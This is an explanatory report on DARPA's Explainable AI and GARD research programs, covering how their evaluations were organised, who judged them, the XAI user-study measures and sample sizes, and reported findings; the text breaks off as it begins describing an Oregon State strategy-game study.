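# DARPA's Explainable AI and GARD programs as government-run shared evaluations

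## What the two programs were and how DARPA runs an evaluation

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) were research programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology research for the US military. XAI ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded teams that tried to build machine-learning systems whose decisions a user could understand. GARD, which DARPA planned as a four-year program starting in December 2019, funded teams that tried to protect machine-learning systems from deliberate attempts to fool them. In each program, a government evaluator separate from the research teams was assigned to test their work.

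DARPA started both programs without a satisfactory way to measure success. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA's call for proposals for XAI, described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research challenge in itself. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the call for GARD, said that existing tests of robustness often relied on simplistic measures with little relevance to security. Both programs therefore had to develop ways to measure success along with the methods being measured. Did they produce evaluations that separate teams shared, and did anything from those evaluations last after the contracts ended?

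### How a DARPA program works

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA has about 100 program managers, who oversee roughly $3 billion a year, and it runs no laboratories. It buys research, mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories. DARPA calls a team under such a contract a "performer".

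Every program starts with a program manager. Applicants submit a résumé and a preliminary proposal for a new program, and successful applicants get a two-year appointment that may be extended to four, according to DARPA's recruiting page *What is a Program Manager?* The Congressional Research Service gives the usual term as three to five years. DARPA managers have unusual freedom. At the National Science Foundation, managers generally inherit existing programs and choose projects mainly by the rankings of peer-review panels, according to the Congressional Research Service. A DARPA manager may consult reviewers but doesn't have to, and needs only the agreement of the office director and the agency's director to support or end a project. One person's idea of success can therefore shape a whole program, including its tests.

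The manager sets out that idea in a solicitation, a public call for proposals formally called a "broad agency announcement". It lists the program's goal, schedule, measures and deliverables, and divides the work into technical areas that teams bid on separately. XAI had one technical area for explainable systems and another for the psychology of explanation. GARD had one for theory and defenses and another for a testbed, software that an evaluator could use to run attacks against those defenses.

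In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA went on to fund 11, plus a psychology team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. At the planned rates, the 11 system-building teams would cost roughly $9 million to $22 million a year, but DARPA's actual spending may have differed.

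DARPA contracts run in phases, and the agency sets goals and schedules tests for each one. In the GARD solicitation, it reserved the right to fund proposals in increments, with options for continued work at the end of a phase. Under such terms, DARPA can use an evaluation to decide whether to drop a team, as well as to inform the research.

DARPA has about 250 programs under way at any time, and they last three to five years on average, then end. In a notice on its archive of past programs, DARPA explains that it moves the resources to other priorities afterward, and that the people who ran the program typically leave and may no longer be available to answer questions. The agency believes the deadline creates urgency, but critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say the turnover of managers leads to lost institutional memory and duplicated work. The deadline is a particular problem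 for an evaluation, because somebody has to keep the software running and supply fresh test data once researchers have grown used to the old data.

### The common task

DARPA had already solved a measurement problem in speech recognition by using a common task, in which a sponsor tests and compares all teams on one problem with shared data and one scoring rule. This method is the natural standard of comparison for XAI and GARD.

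The first of these speech tests took place in March 1987. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement institute that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year later, specified the test material, as David Pallett describes in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. The research company BBN had written 2,200 sentences on managing naval resources, and Texas Instruments had recorded people reading them. Part of the recordings went to BBN and Carnegie Mellon University as training data. The bureau picked test sentences from another part, 100 for systems that had to handle unfamiliar voices (ten speakers, ten sentences each) and 100 for systems trained on a particular person's voice (four speakers, 25 sentences each). BBN and Carnegie Mellon received the test sentences in the last week of February and were to report their results at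 a meeting in March.

A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right without adding or dropping any. The percentage of correct sentences had to be calculated over all the test sentences, including those the system could not interpret. The organizers also specified how to count words, treating "it's" and "Hong Kong" as one word each and "Bering Strait" as two. Without such conventions, two groups could report different error rates for identical output.

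This first round was loosely controlled. Each laboratory could use its own scoring software. Both had the full list of 2,200 sentences, and Pallett noted that some of the grammars they used to narrow down possible word sequences had been fitted to the whole list, including the test sentences. The rules forbade tuning a system on the test material, but they allowed so many exceptions for demonstrating different methods that Pallett acknowledged the exceptions limited the material's future use. In a live test, visitors read sentences to the machines, and the systems recognized only three to five of them in half an hour. But DARPA and the bureau repeated the exercise in October 1987, in June 1988 and twice in 1989, and DARPA went on to organize most of its speech and language research this way.

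The common task lets a sponsor compare results, because the data and scoring stay the same and only the systems differ. Repeated tests show whether the systems are improving. A sponsor that chooses the test data also relies less on a contractor's word for how well a system works, which was an early motive for using common tasks in speech research. The effect on researchers may matter more in the long run. Groups that work on the same data can study each other's results closely and borrow the methods that scored well, and newcomers can join without first collecting data or inventing a measure.

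In a looser arrangement, teams share measures and procedures but apply them to different problems. Such a shared evaluation framework can show whether each method helped in its own setting, but it cannot rank the methods, because a higher score may only reflect an easier problem. Under the XAI solicitation, teams would choose their own test problems at first and work on common ones later.

Speech recognition was also better suited to a common task than the subjects of XAI and GARD were, because the words the speaker had read out served as an answer key for the test sentences.

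### Models whose decisions users cannot follow

A bank may reject a loan application because a machine-learning model scored it as too risky, yet neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell what in the application led to that score. McGill University's *A new research trend?* (2016), a news item on the XAI solicitation, used bank loans and the screening of job applications to explain the problem, and added that even a system's programmers may not understand its inner workings.

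This was less of a problem with earlier AI systems. They applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. Machine-learning systems build their own internal representations from data. In a neural network, these are large arrays of numbers, and a record of the arithmetic explains very little to a loan officer.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), by David Gunning and David Aha, defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. This is broader than giving a reason for each decision. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that the user would be a domain expert with no expertise in machine learning. The usual example was an intelligence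 analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations deserve a closer look and which are false alarms.

The solicitation gave bidders three example strategies. In "deep explanation," a team modifies a neural network so that people can understand its internal features, or trains a second network to explain the first one's decisions in words. In "interpretable models," the team uses a different kind of model from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules. In "model induction," the team treats the original model as a black box, observes how its outputs change with its inputs, and fits a simpler model that approximates this behavior. With the loan model, the team might vary the applicant's income and debts and note where the decision changes.

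The Explainable AI program started from the hypothesis that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. The 2016 solicitation called the tension between accuracy and explainability inherent. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" an inherent tension, and they described their graph of it as notional, so it illustrates a belief rather than measured data.

Explanations can't be scored against an answer key. An explanation from an approximate model can be clear and persuasive but still misstate why the original model made its decision, so a user's approval proves little. Gunning and Aha concluded that evaluators have to judge explanations by how much they help people, which requires psychological experiments with human subjects. These experiments are slower and more expensive than counting wrong words, and their results depend on the subjects and their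 task.

### Inputs made to fool a model

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, used the example of a stop sign whose appearance has been altered. A human driver can still read it easily, but a self-driving car's vision software mistakes it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign, and the car accelerates through the junction.

The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual formal definition, a classifier *f* gives an input *x* its correct label *y*, so *f*(*x*) = *y*. An adversarial example is an altered input *x* + δ for which *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, where the alteration δ stays within a size limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For a photograph, the limit might cap how much any single pixel can change, so that a person doesn't notice the alteration. Physical attacks such as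 the one on the stop sign allow visible changes. A related attack, data poisoning, tampers with the model's training examples.

DARPA excluded general robustness to noise, such as the effects of bad weather on inputs, from GARD. In the solicitation, DARPA reasoned that an attacker may be able to reliably produce inputs that are so improbable under random noise that an engineer could ignore them. Average performance under ordinary disturbances therefore gives little assurance against an attacker.

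By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, and DARPA described the result as an arms race that the defenders were losing. In its solicitation, DARPA singled out adversarial training as a promising method. This method searches for harmful alterations within the size limit during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly, which protects against any attack that stays inside the limit, whatever algorithm finds it. But the training is slow, and the protection holds only for the chosen way of measuring size. For example, a cap on the change to each pixel does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. GARD aimed to find defenses against broad categories of attack, and the theory to explain when they would work.

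There is an answer key here, since the sign does say "stop", but the difficulty of the test is not fixed. In the speech evaluations the recordings stayed the same whatever the contestants built, whereas an attacker can study a defense and choose the input accordingly. A high score may therefore mean that the defense is strong, or only that the attack was weak.

### Timeline and program managers

| | XAI | GARD |
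|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | 10 August 2016 | 12 February 2019 |
| Start | May 2017 | 1 December 2019 (planned) |
| Phase 1 | 18 months: technology demonstrations | 12 months: defenses for a single sensor |
| Phase 2 | 30 months: comparative evaluations | 18 months: defenses for several sensors |
| Phase 3 | None | 18 months: mixed types of sensor, and defenses that adapt |
| Program managers | David Gunning, then Matt Turek | Hava Siegelmann, then Bruce Draper |

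The phases in the table follow the solicitations, which came out when Gunning and Siegelmann were the managers. In May 2022, the Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a short project summary, listed Turek as project lead, and its counterpart, *GARD* (2022), listed Draper.

DARPA's terms of employment make such handovers likely. According to its current recruiting page, program managers serve at most four years. Each program was scheduled to take about four years and nine months from solicitation to end, and a manager needs time before the solicitation to work out the idea. The person who designs an evaluation will therefore often have left before the last results come in.

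Draper wanted people outside the program to use its tests. MeriTalk, a trade publication, quoted him as saying that cryptography had improved because anyone could attack it. The program's researchers released a testbed, a software toolbox, a dataset and training materials, which DARPA's *GARD* page offers to the wider research community.

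## Setting the test problems and choosing who judges

Before scoring begins, the sponsor has to decide who picks the problem, who runs the test, and whose computers the systems run on. DARPA made different choices in XAI and GARD, and those choices largely determined whether anyone could compare results across teams.

### The plan for XAI

DARPA offered XAI bidders two problem areas. In "data analytics", a system would pick out events of interest in a mixed collection of video, images and other data, and an analyst would decide which of its recommendations to pursue. In "autonomy", a system would learn by trial and error to carry out simulated missions, for instance by controlling a drone, and an operator would decide when to rely on it in future. According to the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA chose these areas because they paired two important kinds of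 machine learning with two military needs, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

In the solicitation, DARPA planned for each team to spend Phase 1, the first 18 months, on its own test problem while the government evaluator worked with the teams to define common problems in each area. Phase 2 would have two rounds of tests on the common problems, about a year apart. The evaluator would hand out training data or a simulator, along with a description of the tasks users might face. Each team would build a system, and the evaluator would measure both the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped people do the task. The evaluator would also run existing machine-learning methods on the same problem, with a basic interface, as a baseline. The specific problems would change between rounds to keep teams from over-engineering their systems for one problem.

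This is close to the speech tests of 1987. The one large difference is that the sponsor of the speech tests fixed the problem before the teams were tested on it, whereas the number and nature of XAI's common problems would depend on what the winning bidders proposed. The delay let teams start work at once and let the evaluator see what the different methods needed before committing to a test. But it also meant that a team could pick a problem that suited its method, and would have worked on that problem for a year and a half by the time a common one arrived.

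DARPA saw this risk and asked for problems general enough to be useful for several approaches, so that the program would not end up with a separate, tailored problem for each project. At the meeting for prospective bidders, it suggested considering problems that could grow into an open, international competition. But its written answers to bidders' questions tended to encourage separate problems. DARPA's first priority for a Phase 1 problem was that it be "creative and compelling," its second that it fall within one of the two areas, and its last that it closely match the multimedia or drone problem in the solicitation. DARPA also allowed teams to build new datasets and simulators, adding "but don't spend too much money."

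### What the 11 teams chose

Three teams chose to work in both areas, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. The table follows the list that Gunning and Aha published in 2019. StarCraft II is a strategy video game, and the "questions about images" are tasks in which a system answers a written question about a picture.

| Team leader | Area | Phase 1 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Driving; StarCraft II; questions about images; recognizing activities |
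| Charles River Analytics | Both | Atari games; StarCraft II; detecting pedestrians; recognizing activities in video |
| UCLA | Both | A robot doing everyday tasks in virtual reality; driving in a video game; events seen by a network of cameras |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | A custom-built strategy game; StarCraft II |
| PARC | Autonomy | Simulated drone missions |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Standard simulated control tasks; the electrical grid; service robots; educational software |
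| SRI International | Data analytics | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Questions about images and video |
| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Activities in cooking and biology-laboratory recordings |
| Texas A&M | Data analytics | Social media posts, news sites and photographs |
| Rutgers | Data analytics | Images, collections of text, questions about images, events in films |

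DARPA had used ArduPilot, a drone simulator, as its example for the autonomy area. Of the six teams working on autonomy, only the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) listed ArduPilot in 2019. Berkeley had listed it in 2017 but later turned to driving and StarCraft II.

The 11 teams' systems were too different to share a single test problem. A system that answers questions about photographs, for example, cannot fly a drone. Even a common problem in each area would have compared at most eight teams in data analytics and six in autonomy. But some of the teams' work overlapped. Four had systems that answered questions about images, and three named StarCraft II. In a November 2017 program update, DARPA showed candidate common problems in four families: visual question answering, activity recognition, strategy games and vehicle control. These were close to what many teams were already doing, so common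 tests for groups of three or four teams looked feasible.

### The missing common problems

The schedule in that update still had the teams refine and test their systems "against common problems" in a phase called "Comparative Evaluations". The version that Gunning and Aha printed in 2019 called the same phase "Government Evaluations" and omitted the words about common problems. Their text described Phase 2 as evaluations on problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator."

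The new wording omits both "common" and "comparative", which suggests that DARPA had at least loosened the plan. A common set was still possible under this wording, because the evaluator was always supposed to consult the teams.

Later publications also suggest that the teams worked on different problems. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, reported a study in which users had to work out which drone was better for a mission, continuing the problem PARC had started with. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a study on Amidar, the Atari game that Charles River had used in Phase 1. Participants watched three game-playing agents in 12 video sequences and judged whether each agent was acceptable, then looked at 36 frozen frames and predicted what the agents would do. A sponsor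 could not tell from either task whether the drone team or the Atari team had the better explanations.

Matt Turek, Gunning's successor, also presented the program's results team by team in a set of slides, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. The slides showed Berkeley's method distinguishing similar kinds of birds, dogs and aircraft, a Rutgers system that explained to radiologists why it had diagnosed a collapsed lung, and a Carnegie Mellon tool for finding image classifiers that someone had sabotaged during training. The Carnegie Mellon tool is not closely related to autonomy, the only area in which the team was listed in 2019, though DARPA had told bidders that each team would stay with its chosen area throughout. These may have been showcase results rather than the formal tests, but the evaluation report that Turek cited for the user studies covers Phase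 1, when every team had its own problem.

Neither Gunning and Aha nor Turek named a common problem used in Phase 2 or said that DARPA had dropped the idea. It is unclear whether the evaluator ever set one.

There is a reasonable case for having dropped the common problem. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, their retrospective on the Charles River project, that explanations have to be highly tailored to their scenario. If so, results on a common problem partly reflect how much work each team put into fitting its explanations to that problem, and the ranking might not hold on the next one. But the same finding also supports keeping a common problem, because a sponsor would want to know whether a method still helps users outside the setting its inventors tailored it for, and tests on problems the inventors chose cannot show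 that.

The teams did share a procedure. For Phase 1, the evaluator prepared a template with the psychology team's help. Each team chose a problem, trained a model, and ran experiments comparing users who saw explanations with users who did not, using the same categories of measures. On the available evidence, XAI ran a shared evaluation framework, but it gave DARPA no sound basis for ranking the 11 approaches.

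### GARD's scenarios

DARPA gave the GARD teams much less say. In the GARD solicitation, it assigned the government evaluator to devise a series of "evaluation scenarios". Teams could suggest scenarios, but the evaluator would decide which to use. Each scenario would combine a task and a dataset with a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows and can change. It would also limit the resources the attacker and defender could use. In one Phase 1 task, for example, a system would have to identify which of 20 people with the same accent and language was speaking.

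The government would also specify which published attacks to use, at the start of the program and again before later evaluations. A separate testbed team would then implement those attacks and the standard defenses that served as a baseline. In GARD, someone other than a defense's developers would launch the attack, which dealt with a weakness in much of the earlier research. Researchers who test their own defense also choose how hard to attack it, and they may stop too soon.

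DARPA promised the teams ample notice of the scenarios. It also excluded the development of new attacks from the program and relied on those already in the literature, so a defense team could study every attack it might face. Advance notice made the contest between teams fairer but less realistic, because a real attacker would give no warning and might use an unpublished method.

GARD's tests also varied between teams. Every team that built practical defenses had to take part in the tests on still images and in those on audio, video or both. A comparison on video would therefore include fewer teams than one on images. Teams could also choose whether to defend against altered inputs, poisoned training data or both. DARPA assessed the theoretical work mainly through publications, and encouraged but did not require those researchers to use the testbed. GARD was still set up as a common task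 for the practical defenses, because those competing in a given scenario would face the same task, data and attacks and be scored on the same measures.

### Whose computers the systems ran on

One bidder asked whether the XAI evaluation would be "over the fence", meaning that a team would hand its software to the evaluator and take no further part. DARPA said it would not. Each team would run its system on its own computers during the test, and the evaluator would reach it through a web page. The team would also provide a connection, specified by the evaluator, for feeding in data. In another answer, DARPA mentioned plugging the systems into "an evaluation platform", evidently through a remote connection.

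This suited research software, which often works only on the machine where its developers wrote it. A web page was also a practical way to let test users try the system, and if something broke during a session, the people who understood the code were there to fix it.

An evaluator who reaches a system over the web has less control over it and has to take the team's word that nobody changed it between participants. Repeating the test later is even harder, because the team has to keep its server running after the contract ends. DARPA required the XAI teams to deliver their source code, but receiving code at the end of a program is not the same as testing the delivered version.

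For GARD, DARPA wanted one testbed that could host many kinds of defense and that other organizations could use. When the defense and the attack run in the same software, an evaluator can repeat a test, change a single setting, or run last year's defense against this year's attack. But each team must also adapt its defense to the testbed, and a method that fits poorly may be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its security.

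The subject matter explains part of the contrast. A computer can attack an image classifier thousands of times without supervision, but XAI's central test required human subjects.

### Keeping the judges apart from the judged

DARPA chose the evaluator for each program directly, without inviting bids. For XAI it chose the Naval Research Laboratory, and the laboratory's David Aha led the evaluation. In 2017, DARPA listed four others on his team: one from the laboratory, two from the contractor Knexus and one from the University of California, Riverside.

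The laboratory was not part of any of the 11 teams, so it had no system of its own to favor. It was less independent of DARPA. Aha wrote the 2019 progress paper with Gunning, who was managing the program Aha was evaluating, and the research teams' leaders contributed to it. That is a normal way to report on a research program, but it isn't an outside audit. A government evaluator protects the sponsor from teams that exaggerate, but it does little to protect the public from a sponsor that wants its program to look successful.

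The XAI evaluator also did less of the judging than its title implies. DARPA told bidders that the teams would set the rules for the Phase 1 evaluations and conduct them themselves. In Phase 2 the government would take over most of the work, with help from the teams. According to DARPA's slides for bidders, the psychology team, not the evaluator, would check the team's model of explanation against the results of the other teams' evaluations.

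The programs differed most in what they let a single organization do. In GARD, an organization could bid to build both defenses and the testbed, but if DARPA selected it for defenses, it could not receive any part of the testbed work. DARPA said this rule was meant to avoid conflicts of interest and ensure objective results. An organization that built both could favor its own defense in ways an outsider would struggle to detect, such as implementing an attack poorly or choosing a weak baseline. It would also know the test details before its competitors did.

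A group that is good at building defenses usually has to know how to break them, but the ban forced such a group to choose between the two roles. DARPA also planned to fund only one testbed team, so if that team did poor work, every defense in the program would be poorly tested. The ban applied to the bidding organization, identified by its government registration code. For subcontractors and consultants, DARPA relied on a general duty to disclose conflicts and explain how the bidder would manage them.

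XAI had no such ban, and DARPA allowed the same organization to win awards for both an explainable system and the psychology of explanation. The psychology team was supposed to advise the evaluator on how to measure explanations, so an organization that won both would have helped write the measures for its own system. But the rule also let DARPA draw on a small pool of experts, and it served one of the program's aims by letting people who studied explanation work closely with people who built explainable systems.

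No lead organization received both kinds of award, since the Florida institute that won the psychology work did not lead a system-building team. But some individuals had ties to more than one team. DARPA listed Peter Pirolli as a member of the psychology team in 2017, and he later wrote about the PARC drone system with Stefik and colleagues. Eric Ragan of Texas A&M was listed on two of the competing teams. These overlaps suggest that strict separation would have been difficult in a field where the same people worked on several projects, but they don't show that anyone biased a test.

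Both solicitations also contained a wider DARPA rule that normally bars a contractor from doing research for the agency while providing technical support to its offices. This rule keeps people who help run DARPA's programs from competing for its money. GARD needed the additional ban because the wider rule does not cover a research team that helps design its own test.

### The planned scale of XAI

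Based on the team numbers and yearly rates DARPA gave bidders, building the systems would cost between about $26 million (8 teams at the lowest rate) and $96 million (12 teams at the highest) over the planned four years. For the 11 teams that DARPA funded, the range is $35 million to $88 million. These ranges are based on planning figures, not records of spending. The GARD solicitation gives no basis for a similar estimate because the size of the awards depended on the quality of the proposals and the money available.

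The XAI cost range covers only the teams that built systems. The psychology team and the evaluator would cost extra. The evaluator was supposed to supply the Phase 2 test data, recruit the human subjects, obtain ethics approval for the experiments and analyze the results.

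## Measuring whether explanations help users, and what the studies found

Many of the measures that the XAI teams shared came from the program's psychology team. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents the team's questionnaires and the theory behind them.

### From a clear explanation to a better decision

The theory starts with a user receiving a recommendation and an explanation from the system. If the explanation is good and satisfies the user, it should improve the user's mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works and what it will do. A better mental model should then help the user perform the task and rely on the system only when it is right. The teams could measure each step.

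| Measure | Source of the evidence | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Researchers who did not build the system | Whether the explanation is clear, detailed and complete |
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings after working with the system | Whether users feel they understand |
| Mental model | Users' predictions and descriptions | Whether users actually understand |
| Task performance | Results of the user and system together | Whether decisions improve |
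| Appropriate trust | Users' choices to follow or overrule the system | Whether users follow good advice and reject bad advice |

Suppose a loan officer sees that a system rejected an applicant, with a short credit history listed as the main reason. She may find this explanation clear and satisfying. Her mental model has improved if she can now predict what the system will do with the next applicant. Her performance has improved if she approves more loans that customers repay. She shows appropriate trust if she overrules the system when the short history is misleading, for example because a reliable borrower has just moved from another country.

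Any of these links can fail. The officer might understand the system but be too busy to check its advice. So Hoffman and colleagues presented the links as hypotheses to test. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of their work, calls the original model "deficient" as a psychological account and says people rarely make sense of a complex system in one pass. The chain is therefore more useful as a list of things to measure than as a theory of how people learn.

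DARPA had originally listed users' ability to identify and correct the system's errors as an "extra credit" measure. Gunning and Aha left it out of their 2019 table of measures. They included the accuracy of the underlying model because a team could make a system easier to explain by making it less accurate.

### The questionnaires

The goodness checklist has seven yes-or-no items, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough, whether it helps the reader use the system, and whether it indicates how accurate the system is. Hoffman and colleagues wanted researchers outside the team that built the system to fill in the checklist, since the builders already believe their explanations are good.

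None of the seven items covers whether the explanation is true of the model, so an explanation could pass them all and still give the wrong reason for a decision. In slides on the measures, Hoffman (2019) listed "veridicality or fidelity" among the criteria that the research literature gives for good explanations, but an outside judge reading a plausible sentence usually can't check it against the model's calculations.

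The satisfaction scale covers nearly the same qualities, but users complete it after working with the system. In the 2018 version, they rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One is "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." Others are about whether the explanation seems complete, is useful to the person's goals, and lets them judge when to trust the system. The 2023 version omits the statement about when to trust the system.

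Hoffman and colleagues chose the items by asking 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers to rate nine candidate statements as essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one about irrelevant details, which many raters found confusing. Some raters may have been helping to choose questions for tests of their own systems. Answers to the scale were consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, was 0.86), but this only means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest.

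The team also tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at the Florida institute rated explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control. The good versions scored about 13 points higher on average, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This was an easy test, because the researchers had written the bad versions to be sparse, partly irrelevant and sometimes wrong. An XAI evaluator would more often have to compare two competent explanations, or detect a fluent one that misrepresents the model.

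### Finding out what users understand

People can feel that they understand a system when they don't, so the psychology team recommended testing users' mental models directly. A researcher can ask them to predict the system's next decision, find a planted mistake in an explanation, draw a diagram of how the system works, or describe it in their own words.

One way to score a user's description is to compare it with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues illustrated this with an expert's explanation of cruise control, which they broke into ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete statements. One statement was that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A scorer counts how many of the expert's statements also appear in the user's description, so a user who gives three of the six gets 50% for completeness. The method gives a detailed picture, but someone has to transcribe and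 code every answer.

Predictions are much quicker to score, but a user can guess correctly for the wrong reason. Hoffman and colleagues therefore wanted users to state their confidence and justify each prediction as well. They also advised using more than one method. In earlier research they cited, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better, and operators of a simulated industrial process performed well while misunderstanding it. To save effort, Hoffman and colleagues suggested testing the mental models of 10 to 12 participants in depth. If those results matched task performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

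### Why satisfied users can trust the wrong answers

The trust questionnaire has eight statements that users rate on a five-point scale, such as "I am wary of the [tool]". Another is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". A user who knows that the tool makes mistakes should disagree. The questionnaire therefore measures how much people trust the tool, but not whether that trust was appropriate in each case.

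Satisfaction and appropriate trust can diverge widely, as in this invented example. An analyst's system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of users sees explanation A, a fluent argument for every recommendation. Another sees explanation B, which lists the evidence for and against and takes more effort to read.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
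| System right, user accepts | 76 | 68 |
| System right, user rejects | 4 | 12 |
| System wrong, user accepts | 16 | 4 |
| System wrong, user rejects | 4 | 16 |
| Appropriate reliance | (76 + 4) / 100 = 80% | (68 + 16) / 100 = 84% |

Users prefer explanation A, but someone who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would also reach 80%. Explanation A did not make users better at deciding when to rely on the system. Users of B accept only 20% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 80% for A, but they also reject 15% of the right ones.

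The four-point gap in appropriate reliance understates this difference because the system is right most of the time. An evaluator needs separate rates for right and wrong recommendations, and needs to know how harmful each kind of mistake is. With these numbers, B is the better choice unless rejecting a correct recommendation does more than one and a half times as much harm as accepting an incorrect one.

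Hoffman and colleagues distinguished a measure from a "metric", which is a measure with a threshold for acceptable performance. They noted that a surgeon who succeeds in 90% of operations might be in trouble if the operations are for carpal tunnel syndrome, but would be remarkable in spinal surgery. A psychological scale can't set such a threshold. "Metrics come from policy", they wrote, which in the Explainable AI program would leave the thresholds to DARPA or the eventual users.

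### The four experimental conditions

The evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha published called for four conditions:

- Users perform the task with the explainable system but see no explanations.
- Users see an explanation for every decision or action.
- Users see partial explanations, with some features removed.
- Users work with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Users who see full explanations and users who see none work with the same underlying model, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanations. The partial versions help a team find out which features matter. Comparison with the unexplainable system is a harder test. Suppose users succeed 70% of the time without explanations and 75% with them, but users of a more accurate, unexplainable system succeed 78% of the time. The explanations help, but users would do better with the unexplainable system.

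The experiment itself can also change how people think. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warned in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, their review of earlier research for the program, that experimental procedures can force users to explain the system to themselves. If a researcher keeps asking people what the system will do next, even those who see no explanations will start looking for patterns. The difference between them and people who do see explanations may then be smaller than in ordinary use, where nobody asks such questions.

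### How many people a test needs

Suppose half of all users succeed at a task without explanations, and a team wants to find out whether explanations raise this to 60%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (in either direction) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each person attempts the task once, the number of people in each group has to be about

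n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The first term reflects the two conventions, the second reflects the random variation in the two groups, and the last reflects the size of the effect. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, smaller improvements require many more participants to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 people per group.

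At 385 people per group, a test of all four conditions requires 1,540 people, and one such test for each of the 11 teams requires 16,940. Turek reported 12,700 participants in the program's user studies, or about 1,150 per team, which is enough for about three groups of this size. DARPA's studies varied, so this average only indicates the scale, but the program had enough participants to detect moderate effects in some studies, though not in all of them.

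About 10,800 of the 12,700 participants worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. If the teams had split the supervised participants evenly across 11 four-condition tests, each group would have had about 43 people. With groups that small, a team would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 78%, and could easily miss a smaller one.

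Unsupervised participants are easier to recruit in large numbers, but DARPA wanted systems for experts such as intelligence analysts. A study of paid volunteers can show whether an explanation is understandable, but it is weaker evidence about an analyst with years of experience and other sources to consult.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by giving each person several decisions to make. Those decisions are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. With 14 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between any two decisions by the same person, the requirement falls from 385 people per group to about 99, rather than to the 28 that would be enough if the decisions were independent. Longer sessions also tire people. Participants who have already seen the explanations are no longer new users, so an evaluator cannot repeat the test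 on them as one can rerun a speech recognizer on the same recordings.

### What DARPA reported from the user studies

Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. He also reported that explanations help only when the task is hard enough. They help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases. However, the mental effort of interpreting them can make users perform worse.

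These conditions are plausible, and they leave designers a fairly narrow range of cases in which explanations can help. A user who already gets nearly every case right has little to gain from an explanation. Explanations have the most to offer in hard cases, but a user working on a hard case may have little attention to spare for one.

The finding about errors also affects how to interpret an average. Suppose an explanation makes users 30 percentage points more likely to catch a wrong recommendation and has no effect on how they treat right ones. The average improvement would be 15 points in a test where the system is wrong half the time, but only 3 points in a workplace where it is wrong 10% of the time. A team can therefore honestly report a large benefit from a test with many errors, even if users would barely notice the benefit in practice.

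Turek's summary does not give the size of these effects or the number of studies behind each one. It draws on the Phase 1 evaluation report, so the findings may reflect little of the later tests. They are better read as DARPA's judgment of its evidence than as measured results.

In Berkeley's driving research, people could advise a self-driving system through written rules, which could supply knowledge that its training had missed. Turek reported that this made driving safer and increased trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The safety gain is the more useful result, since greater trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

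### Oregon State's strategy game

The Oregon State team ran one of the clearest tests of whether the type of explanation matters. In the study by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, 124 people watched an AI play a simple game. The AI controlled a tank in the middle of four areas and chose which one to attack to get the highest score.

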